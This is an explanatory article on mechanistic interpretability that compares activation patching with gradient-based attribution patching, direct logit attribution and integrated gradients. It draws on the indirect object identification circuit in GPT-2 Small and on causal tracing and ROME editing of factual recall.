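# Cheap estimates of which model components matter, compared with activation patching

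## Three ways to measure how much a component matters

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces one part's activity with the activity it had on a different input, and records how much the output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained models, commonly treat the method as the standard for judging other measures of importance. Activation patching is slow because each part needs its own run of the network, and a large language model has millions or billions of parts.

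Researchers therefore often use estimates that score every part at once. Some multiply the change in a part's activity by the gradient of the output. Others measure how far a part's output points along a direction that favours the right answer. Both take far less compute than activation patching, and they are often good enough. But they can miss a part that has a large effect on the output, or give a high score to one whose contribution later layers cancel. Zhang and Wang (*When Attribution Patching Lies*, 2026) warn that such errors can lead researchers who rely on the scores to wrong accounts of how a model works.

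### What a transformer adds up

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a possible next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector called the residual stream at each token position. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. In each layer, attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) take the stream as input and add vectors to it. An attention head moves information to its position from earlier ones. An MLP works on each position separately and consists of many neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function such as $\max(0, x)$ to a weighted sum of its inputs.

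Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the heads of a layer work independently of one another and that their outputs simply add. The stream after the last layer is then

$$z = e + \sum_c o_c,$$

where $e$ is the embedding and $o_c$ the output of component $c$ at that position. A component here is any part whose activity a researcher can replace separately: a head, a neuron, or the output of a whole layer. To get the logits, the model divides $z$ by a scale $\sigma$ that depends on the size of $z$, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving aside a learned gain that one can fold into the matrix, the logit of a token is the dot product of $z/\sigma$ with that token's column.

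So a component can change a logit in two ways. It can contribute directly, if its output lies along the token's unembedding column. It can also act indirectly, by changing the input to a later head or MLP and therefore that head or MLP's output.

### Matched prompts and a single number

The activations for a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in" carry many facts, including that the text is English, that it is a statement about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) isolate the landmark by pairing this prompt with "The Louvre is in", which shares the other facts. The prompt that elicits the behaviour under study is called the clean prompt, and the altered one is called the corrupted prompt. Pairing the original prompt with its Italian translation would instead locate the components that carry the language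 of the text. Patching finds only components whose activations differ between the two prompts.

The output also has to come down to one number, the metric. The usual choice is the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer, here

$$M = \text{logit}(\text{Rome}) - \text{logit}(\text{Paris}).$$

A component that raises the logits of all city names equally leaves $M$ unchanged. $M$ is also linear in the residual stream, apart from the scale $\sigma$, while probabilities are not. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting level. However, the logit difference can make a damaging patch look like a restorative one. Paris has the higher logit on the corrupted prompt, so $M$ is negative, and a patch that only disrupts the model and flattens its logits will raise $M$ towards zero.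 Checking the two logits separately reveals this.

### Activation patching and its two directions

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of a component on a prompt pair in a way that amounts to

$$\Delta_c = M\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(o_c \leftarrow o_c(x_{\text{corr}}))\big) - M(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

The "do" comes from the mathematics of causation and marks an intervention, in which the researcher sets the component's output directly, regardless of its inputs. This takes three runs. The first uses the corrupted prompt and stores $o_c(x_{\text{corr}})$. The second uses the clean prompt and gives the baseline. The third uses the clean prompt again, but replaces the output of $c$ with the stored value and recomputes all later layers from there. The result $\Delta_c$ is the patching effect. A strongly negative value means that the preference for Rome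 depended on the component's clean activation. With many prompt pairs, researchers average the effects, and Kramár and colleagues rank components by the absolute value of that average.

This formula describes putting a corrupted activation into a clean run, which researchers call noising. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as a test of whether a component is necessary for the behaviour and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use two tiny circuits to show that noising and denoising are not symmetric.

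Suppose components A and B feed a third component, C, and only C connects to the output. Each value is 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted. If C computes A AND B, noising either A or B changes the output from 1 to 0, which shows that both matter. Denoising A alone changes nothing, because B is still corrupted and C needs both. If C instead computes A OR B, noising A alone has no effect, because B is still clean and keeps the output at 1. The same holds for noising B, so a researcher who only noises single components would conclude that neither matters. Denoising either one fully restores the output.

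| C computes | Output when only A is noised | Output when only A is denoised |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| A OR B | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| A + B | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

The bottom row comes from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which added plain summation to the list and proved that noising recovers complete AND and summation gates, while denoising recovers complete OR and summation gates. In the paper's experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often joined paths that had different functions and were all necessary. Most methods for finding circuits, the subsets of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour, rely on noising, so they tend to miss backup paths.

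In denoising, patching one component can be enough to restore the answer even if that component does little of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one later neuron, which responds to the two words together. Noising identifies both the head and the neuron, but denoising identifies only the neuron. Patching the neuron alone restores the answer completely because its stored activation comes from a clean run and so already includes the head's effect.

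### Ablation

When a researcher has no suitable partner prompt, or wants to know how the model performs without a component, they can use ablation, which removes the component's contribution. A transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes, so the researcher has to choose a replacement. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the usual options. Zero ablation replaces $o_c(x)$ with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of inputs, $\mathbb{E}[o_c(X')]$. Resample ablation replaces it with $o_c(X')$, the output on another input $X'$ drawn at random from the set. Noising with a matched prompt is similar to resample ablation, except that the researcher chooses the other input deliberately.

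*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. If a head's output stays close to some large constant vector, zeroing it is a drastic change. Using the mean avoids this, though the mean, like zero, may be a value that the component never takes on any real input. Resampled values do come from real inputs, but the measured effect depends on which input is used. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts because the effect varied substantially from one to the next. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the set of inputs and preserve whatever is constant. If every prompt in the set is an English sentence, a component that signals "this is English" will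 survive either ablation nearly intact.

Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a component's output. The replacement deletes the component's information about the input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers then respond as if the input were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion measures the component's importance, but an ablation score includes both. The choice of replacement can decide the result. *Through the Looking Glass* kept only a circuit, replaced the rest of the model, and found that the model's prediction was preserved in 33 percent of cases under zero replacement and 3 percent under resampling.

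### The price of a full sweep

Each intervention takes a forward pass, one complete run of the model. For $n$ prompt pairs and $k$ components, the total is about $nk$ passes, plus the runs that supply the stored values. This is manageable for a few dozen layers. It becomes a problem for smaller components such as neurons, because researchers usually treat the same neuron at each token position as a separate place to intervene. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion of these places for Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a thousand forward passes per second, patching them all for one prompt pair would take a month.

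### The gradient estimate

Attribution patching replaces the intervention with a straight-line forecast. The gradient of the metric with respect to a component's activation gives the rate at which $M$ changes as that activation moves a little, and multiplying it by the whole distance between the clean and corrupted activations gives the estimate

$$\hat\Delta_c = \big(a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}\big)\cdot \nabla_a M(a_{\text{clean}}).$$

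This formula is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. Researchers had used similar formulas to prune neural networks before Neel Nanda proposed this one as a stand-in for patching. It takes less computation than patching because backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train these models, computes the gradient at every component in a single backward pass. According to Kramár and colleagues, the whole method takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many components there are. That makes it practical to scan a whole model and then patch only the highest-ranked components.

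The scan's false negatives are more serious than its false positives. If a component ranks high but does nothing, patching it will reveal the mistake. But nobody will patch the low-ranked components, so any with a large patching effect will be missed.

The gradient accounts for later layers, since backpropagation runs through them, but it misses any change in how those layers respond as the activation moves from one value to the other.

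### The projection

The other shortcut uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum. The direction that raises Rome over Paris is the difference between their two columns of the unembedding matrix, so a component's immediate contribution to the logit difference is the length of its output along that direction:

$$o_c \cdot d, \qquad d = \frac{W_U[:,\text{Rome}] - W_U[:,\text{Paris}]}{\sigma}.$$

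This is direct logit attribution, which needs one forward pass, plus a dot product per component. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) applies it to the choice between "has" and "have" to see which heads and MLPs push towards the correct verb. The same method works for any other direction of interest, and the general name for the resulting length is projection magnitude. Comparing the projection with a patching effect requires the projection of the change, $(o_c(x_{\text{corr}}) - o_c(x_{\text{clean}}))\cdot d$.

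McGrath and colleagues gave this number a causal interpretation. Activation patching measures the total effect of changing a component, which is the change in the output when everything downstream can respond. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other component keeps its value from the original run, so the component can affect the output only directly. With the scale $\sigma$ held fixed, the logits are linear in the components' outputs, so the direct effect of replacing a component's output exactly equals the projection of the change in that output.

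A component at any position before the last has a direct effect of zero on the next token, because its output can reach the final position only through a later attention head. A head that retrieves "Colosseum" and passes it to a later head may therefore be indispensable and still have a direct effect of zero. According to Kramár and colleagues, direct effect is easy to compute but cannot replace patching, because it cannot locate components that contribute to a circuit without producing its output.

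### A worked example

Take a component whose activation is a single number $a$, and let the metric be

$$M(a) = a - \max(0, a - 1).$$

The first term is what the component adds directly to the logit difference. The second term is a later neuron that takes $a$ as input, stays off up to $a = 1$, and above that subtracts all of the excess over 1. So $M$ rises with $a$ up to $a = 1$ and is flat after that. The clean value is $a = 2$ and the corrupted value is $a = 0$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used the same function, written differently, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to show how a gradient can miss a real effect.

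| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | $M(0) - M(2) = 0 - 1$ | −1 |
| Projection | $(0 - 2) \times 1$ | −2 |
| Gradient at the clean value | $(0 - 2) \times 0$ | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted value | $(0 - 2) \times 1$ | −2 |
| Gradient averaged over the path | $(0 - 2) \times \tfrac{1}{2}$ | −1 |

Patching gives −1, which is the total effect by definition. The projection gives −2 because it counts only the component's own term. It treats the later neuron as if it kept subtracting 1 after its input dropped to 0. The neuron actually switches off, which restores 1 of the 2 lost. The total effect is the sum of the direct effect, −2, and the effect through the later neuron, +1.

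At the clean value, the slope of $M$ is 0 because the later neuron exactly cancels any small change in $a$. Multiplying this slope by the distance of −2 would give a false negative, an estimated effect of 0. At the corrupted value, the later neuron is off and the slope is 1. Applying that slope over the whole distance, including the stretch between 1 and 2 where $M$ is flat, gives an estimate twice the true size. In practice, Kramár and colleagues take the gradient in the clean run, while Zhang and Wang introduce attribution patching as a linear approximation around the corrupted activation.

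The projection and the gradients fail for different reasons, as two other changes in the activation show. If the activation goes from 0.8 to 0, the later neuron stays off throughout and every measure in the table gives −0.8. If the activation goes from 2 to 1.5, the true effect is 0. Both gradients give 0, but the projection gives −0.5. The projection is wrong whenever later components respond to the change, even if they respond at a constant rate, while a gradient is wrong only when the slope at its starting point differs from the average slope over the whole change.

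The last row of the table repairs this by averaging the slope over all the points between the two activations. Half the path has slope 1 and half has slope 0, hence the factor of one half. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the technique, integrated gradients, for the inputs of a network. Carried over to an activation, with $\delta = a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}$, it reads

$$\delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_a M(a_{\text{clean}} + t\,\delta)\, dt = M(a_{\text{corr}}) - M(a_{\text{clean}}).$$

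The equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus, which explains the match with patching in the table. In practice one averages over a finite number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues say this takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

For a single component, this average wastes computation, since one extra forward pass would give the same answer exactly. It saves computation only if all components move along their paths together and share the gradient evaluations. The scores then add up to the total change in $M$, but an individual score need not equal that component's patching effect. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Both numbers are 0 in the corrupted run, and they are 1 and 3 in the clean run, so the output is 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. Integrated gradients assigns the entire difference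 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path. Noising either number alone lowers the output to 0, so noising rates them as equally important. Denoising either alone leaves the output at 0, so denoising gives both a score of zero.

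## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small

Indirect object identification is the task of completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", the person who receives the bag. GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, does this reliably. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified the attention heads responsible. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* then used the task to introduce the gradient estimate, which came out of a project at Anthropic in early 2022. The model has only 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers, so a researcher can patch every one and check each estimate against the real effect.

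### The circuit

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time. The model could do this by finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 heads in seven classes do roughly this. In the table, S1 and S2 are the first and second occurrences of the repeated name, and 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

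| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after S1, record which token came before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At S2, attend to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At S2, attend to the token after S1 and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, attend to S2 and steer name movers away from the repeated name |
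| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are ablated |

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with an intervention called path patching. It measures a head's effect on a chosen receiver, excluding any effect that passes through other heads. The receiver can be the logits or the query, key or value input of a later head. The queries and keys together determine where that head attends, and the values determine what it copies from there.

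The researchers first run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, storing the activations from both. They then run the original sentence again, replacing the sending head's output with its output on the three-name version, holding all other heads at their original outputs, and recomputing the MLPs. They record the input the receiver would now get. In a final run, they give the receiver that input and recompute everything after it. A large fall in the logit difference means that the route from the sending head to the receiver matters.

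When the receiver was the logits, patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large fall in the logit difference, and patching head 10.7 or 11.10 caused a large rise. When the receiver was the name movers' queries, the four S-inhibition heads had notably large effects. Patching paths into the values of the S-inhibition heads identified the duplicate token and induction heads, and patching paths into the keys of the induction heads identified the previous token heads.

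Wang and colleagues also tested what the heads do. They computed each name mover's output if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the top five resulting logits more than 95 percent of the time, against less than 20 percent for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they patched in outputs from altered sentences. Reversing only the information about where the repeated name first occurs lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing only the information about which name is repeated lowered it to 1.77, so position matters more than identity.

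In a test of the whole circuit, the contribution of every head outside the circuit was replaced with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. These averages keep the grammar but not the repeated name. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87 percent of its original value.

The circuit is still incomplete. A greedy search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in the logit difference. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Ablating any one MLP did little harm, except in the first layer, but ablating all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task. So recovering these 26 heads is only a partial test of an estimate, and Nanda's main comparison is with activation patching itself.

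### From an intervention to a gradient

Nanda's clean prompt is the sentence about John and Mary above. The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Nanda patches clean activations into the corrupted run, a method called denoising.

The two prompts differ in a single token, so every activation before that token is identical in both runs, and patching it has no effect. The previous token heads act at the token after S1, which comes before the changed token, so patching with this pair cannot detect their contribution.

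GPT-2 Small also favours "John" over "Mary" regardless of the sentence. Nanda estimates this bias at about 1 logit, out of a total logit difference of about 3 on this prompt. To cancel the bias, Nanda recommends averaging over pairs of prompts with the names' roles swapped.

To derive the estimate, choose one activation and let $f(a)$ be the metric when the model runs on the corrupted prompt with that activation set to $a$ and all later layers recomputed. The corrupted run already has the value $a_{\text{corr}}$ there, so $f(a_{\text{corr}})$ is the metric of the unaltered corrupted run. The patching effect is

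$$f(a_{\text{clean}}) - f(a_{\text{corr}}).$$

A Taylor expansion around the corrupted value gives

$$f(a_{\text{clean}}) = f(a_{\text{corr}}) + (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})\cdot\nabla f(a_{\text{corr}}) + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

Dropping the higher-order terms and subtracting $f(a_{\text{corr}})$ from both sides leaves

$$f(a_{\text{clean}}) - f(a_{\text{corr}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})\cdot\nabla f(a_{\text{corr}}).$$

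This is the formula given earlier for noising, with the two prompts exchanged.

The function $f$ is different for every activation, but all the gradients start from the same place, the unaltered corrupted run. That is why a single backward pass is enough for all of them. Each of the method's three runs supplies something to store:

1. A forward pass on the clean prompt supplies $a_{\text{clean}}$ for every activation.
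2. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt supplies $a_{\text{corr}}$ for every activation, as well as the metric.
3. A backward pass from that metric supplies its gradient with respect to every activation.

Here the parameters stay fixed, and the researcher keeps the gradients with respect to the activations instead of the parameter gradients used in training. Each estimate then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum over stored numbers.

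### The saving on GPT-2 XL

Nanda estimates the saving for GPT-2 XL, the largest model of the family. It has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. At the usual 64 dimensions per head, that makes 25 heads in each layer. Patching every head separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes

$$48 \times 25 \times 100 = 120{,}000$$

forward passes. A backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, so attribution patching costs about four forward passes in all. The ratio is 30,000.

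Nanda admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher could patch each head at all positions at once and then look at separate positions only for the heads that matter. The initial sweep would then take 1,200 passes, about 300 times the compute of attribution patching. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, the ratio is 36, and a full sweep of activation patching is so quick that the estimate is hardly needed.

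### Which estimates add up

Because the estimate is linear, the score of an activation is the sum of the scores of its parts. A head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position, and an MLP layer's score is the sum over its neurons. An attention layer's score is the sum over its heads, since the heads of a layer all add their outputs to the stream at the same point and so share one gradient $g$. If $u_h$ is the change in head $h$'s output, then

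$$\sum_h u_h \cdot g = \Big(\sum_h u_h\Big)\cdot g.$$

The right-hand side is the estimate for the whole layer.

Adding scores across layers does not give the effect of patching the heads together, even in a perfectly linear model. Suppose a head in layer 7 outputs $a$, a head in layer 8 reads this and outputs $2a$, and the metric is the layer 8 head's output alone. Let $a$ be 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. The layer 7 head changes by 1 and has a gradient of 2, because its output affects the metric through layer 8, so it scores 2. The layer 8 head changes by 2 and has a gradient of 1, so it also scores 2. Each score is correct for patching that head alone, but their sum is 4 because it counts the same effect at both heads. Patching both heads together changes the metric by only 2.

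Even within a layer, the true effects of patching two heads separately may not add up to the effect of patching them together, although the estimates must. The true effects can fail to add up, for instance, when a later component needs both heads' signals.

### Where the estimates matched

Nanda compared attribution patching with activation patching on this task. Attribution patching was a good approximation for the outputs of heads, attention layers and every MLP layer except the first, and for the heads' queries, keys, values and attention patterns. It was a bad approximation for the first MLP layer and the full residual stream. The estimates for heads were still enough to recover the broad outline of the circuit.

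Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, a paper of which Nanda is a co-author, put numbers on this comparison. They used 100 prompt pairs and eight models, and computed the correlation between the estimates and the patching effects. Five of the models show the range:

| Model | Attention outputs | Residual stream | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.979 | 0.753 | 0.195 |
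| GPT-2 Large | 0.461 | 0.740 | 0.006 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.695 | 0.501 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.942 | 0.391 | 0.910 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.230 | 0.471 |

The GPT-2 Small row fits Nanda's description. The correlation for MLP outputs could be low because of a single layer with large, wrong estimates, even if the other MLP estimates are good. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also single out the first MLP. The attention estimates were the best of the three in six of the eight models, but poor in the other two, GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B. The good result for heads in GPT-2 Small is therefore weak evidence about larger models, where researchers most need a method that takes little compute.

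A correlation can also overstate how accurate the estimates are, because it would be 1 even if every estimate were exactly half the true effect. Zhang and Wang measured the estimates' errors directly in GPT-2 Small and found a median of 5.1 percent for heads and 42.1 percent for the residual stream.

### Why large activations go wrong

A linear approximation is most reliable for small changes. How small they need to be depends on layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each attention layer, each MLP and the unembedding. Ignoring the subtraction of the mean, layer normalisation divides the stream $v$ by its length $|v|$, up to a constant factor.

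The gradient of $v/|v|$ is zero along $v$, because dividing by $|v|$ cancels any stretching. A small change perpendicular to $v$ leaves $|v|$ the same to first order, so normalisation acts on it like division by a constant. One head's output is usually small compared with the residual stream and likely to be nearly perpendicular to it, as unrelated vectors in a space of 768 dimensions almost always are. Normalisation is therefore close to linear for most heads.

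Replacing the whole stream is another matter. Take a stream with three coordinates. The first holds an amount $s$ of content that both prompts share, the second favours "John" and the third favours "Mary". Patching changes $(s, 1, 0)$ into $(s, 0, 1)$, and the metric is the third coordinate minus the second after division by the length $n = \sqrt{s^2+1}$. The metric goes from $-1/n$ to $1/n$, so the true effect is $2/n$. The gradient estimate is

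$$\frac{2}{n} - \frac{1}{n^3},$$

which falls short by a fraction $1/(2n^2)$. With no shared content, the estimate misses half the effect. With $s = 3$, it misses 5 percent.

The error arises because the gradient accounts for the stream getting shorter when the "John" coordinate is removed, but not for it getting longer again when the "Mary" coordinate is added. The "Mary" coordinate starts at zero, and a small increase from zero changes the length only to second order. The more shared content the stream holds, the less either coordinate affects its length.

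The final normalisation alone made attribution patching inaccurate on the residual stream near the last layer. Nanda had expected it to work almost perfectly there, since little remains after that point except a linear map to the logits. Nanda suggests treating the normalisation scale as a constant when computing gradients, which is reasonable as long as the model does not use normalisation as part of its computation.

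Rezaei Jafari and colleagues held the normalisation scale constant in the backward pass and also treated each neuron's nonlinearity as multiplication by a fixed number. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation rose from 0.753 to 0.968 for the residual stream and from 0.195 to 0.992 for MLP outputs, while it fell from 0.979 to 0.962 for attention outputs. This supports Nanda's explanation, but because they made both changes at once, the results do not show how much of the gain came from fixing the normalisation scale.

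Nanda's further explanation for the first MLP is that in GPT-2 Small it seems to work as an extension of the embedding, and later layers use its output where one would expect them to use the token itself. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the model never receives anything halfway between "John" and "Mary", so there is little reason to expect later layers to respond linearly between the two.

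### Forming hypotheses and confirming them

Nanda presents attribution patching as an exploratory method for identifying components that may matter, not for confirming that they do. One way to follow up is to run activation patching on the highest-scoring components. Causal scrubbing is more demanding. It tests a proposed circuit by replacing all the activations that should make no difference if the proposal is right.

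If we use the scores only to choose what to patch next, errors in their size do little harm. A head whose estimate is half its true effect may still rank near the top, and patching it will then measure the effect correctly. A false positive adds only one forward pass, but a false negative matters because that head may never be patched.

False negatives occur even in GPT-2 Small. On 50 prompts for this task, Zhang and Wang found that head 4.11, a previous token head, had the seventh-largest patching effect but ranked 27th by estimated effect. Its estimate was too small by a factor of 4.4. The estimated and true top 20 overlapped by 95 percent, but a researcher who patched only the estimated top 20 would miss this head, which matters if it is an essential step in the circuit. Patching the top 30 would find it and still avoid most of the work of a full sweep, though only a full sweep would show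 that 30 is enough.

Researchers still screen components with gradients and then measure a few exactly. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) also use the exact measurements to correct the estimates for unmeasured components. In their GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80 percent of the total error. They point out that the components with the largest estimated effects may not have the largest errors, so measuring only those components can leave the largest errors uncorrected.

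### Does it fail only where patching fails?

A central part of Nanda's argument is that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails. If so, using attribution patching for a first search would lose little, because a full activation patching sweep would also miss most of the components it missed.

The claim holds for many interactions between components. A name mover's query carries information about which name is repeated, and its keys carry information about where the names are. If these signals are $q$ and $k$, the metric is their product $qk$, and both are 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, then patching $q$ alone gives $1 \times 0 = 0$. The gradient with respect to $q$ is $k = 0$, so the estimate is also 0, and both methods miss the component. Nanda's prompts avoid the problem by leaving the first clause unchanged, which keeps $k$ at 1 in both runs,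 so both methods give the correct effect of 1. In this case, either method can be fixed by using a better prompt pair or patching both signals together.

But suppose one activation carries both signals, as the residual stream may. Activation patching then detects the effect, because patching that activation changes $q$ and $k$ together and moves the metric from 0 to 1. Attribution patching misses it, because both gradients are 0 at the starting point and the estimate is still 0.

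Nanda's own results include cases where only the estimate fails. Activation patching on the residual stream shows clearly that information about the repeated name is at S2 in the early layers and moves to the last token around layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are. The gradient estimates for the same activations are poor, although Nanda says one can still get the gist from them. The estimate also fails for head 4.11, which activation patching ranks seventh.

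Nanda also names saturation as an exception. If an attention weight starts very close to 0 or 1, its gradient is almost zero even when the patch would change it a lot. Kramár and colleagues later found that attribution patching missed some important components in larger models because of saturation. It missed others because their positive and negative effects nearly cancelled. Activation patching detects both kinds. Nanda's claim therefore holds for signals that have to change together in separate components, but it does not rule out errors from the linear approximation itself.

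The estimate may be more useful than activation patching when backup heads compensate for a patched name mover, because activation patching then shows little effect. Nanda suggests that the gradient will often still give such redundant heads a large score, possibly with the wrong sign. That score is a wrong estimate of the patching effect, but it would identify the heads as worth examining.

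## Causal tracing of factual recall

The comparisons so far use activation patching as the standard for judging estimates. But the result of patching depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt, which output metric they use, and how many layers they restore at once. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching that researchers have used to look for where language models store facts, shows how much these choices matter.

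### Damaging the subject and restoring one place

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the activations that lead a model to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL and compared three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers store the residual stream at every token position after every layer.
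2. In the corrupted run, they add random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves, so the model loses much of the information about the subject and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put the clean residual stream back at one token and one layer. All later layers recompute from there.

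The indirect effect of that place is the probability it wins back:

$$\text{IE} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one place restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

Causal tracing is a form of denoising that uses noise instead of a second prompt and measures a probability instead of the logit difference. Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from 27 percent to about 8 percent.

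Restoring the stream worked well at the last token of the prompt in the last layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first result is expected because the model computes its answer from the final vector at that token. Restoring the stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 alone recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss.

The residual stream after layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added at that position, so this result does not show which components are responsible. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer generally had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring ten MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring ten attention layers recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

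Meng and colleagues also restored the stream at the last subject token while holding the MLPs there at their corrupted outputs. Restoring an early layer then had little effect, because its earlier effect had come from giving later MLPs a clean input. Restoring a higher layer worked about as well as before. Holding the attention layers at their corrupted outputs did not produce this difference between early and higher layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject once the model has processed the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

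The averages hide exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name.

### Does a trace show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by changing facts. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key $k$ is the activity of the MLP's neurons at the last subject token. The researchers search for a value $v$ that makes the model give the new answer, and then change the matrix to

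$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top,$$

where $C$ describes the keys that usually occur and $\Lambda$ is the vector that makes $\hat W k = v$. Among all the changes that satisfy this condition, this one disturbs the memory's other entries least. On a set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time.

If facts sit where the traces point, an edit should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this fact by fact. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and used ROME to replace each with a false one at nine different layers in turn. They scored an edit by how much of the possible rise in the false answer's probability it achieved:

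$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

For the same fact and layer, they measured the share of the lost probability that restoring five MLP layers won back.

At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. In a regression over all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent. For many facts, the tracing effect was largest outside the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, but the edits still worked.

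However, there was little variation to explain. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so the last layer alone may account for most of the 94.7 percent. Hase and colleagues also tried four further tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and three further editing methods. These experiments are better evidence because the choice of layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when they trained the model to give the true answer despite a noised subject, a task of little practical use that they designed to resemble causal tracing.

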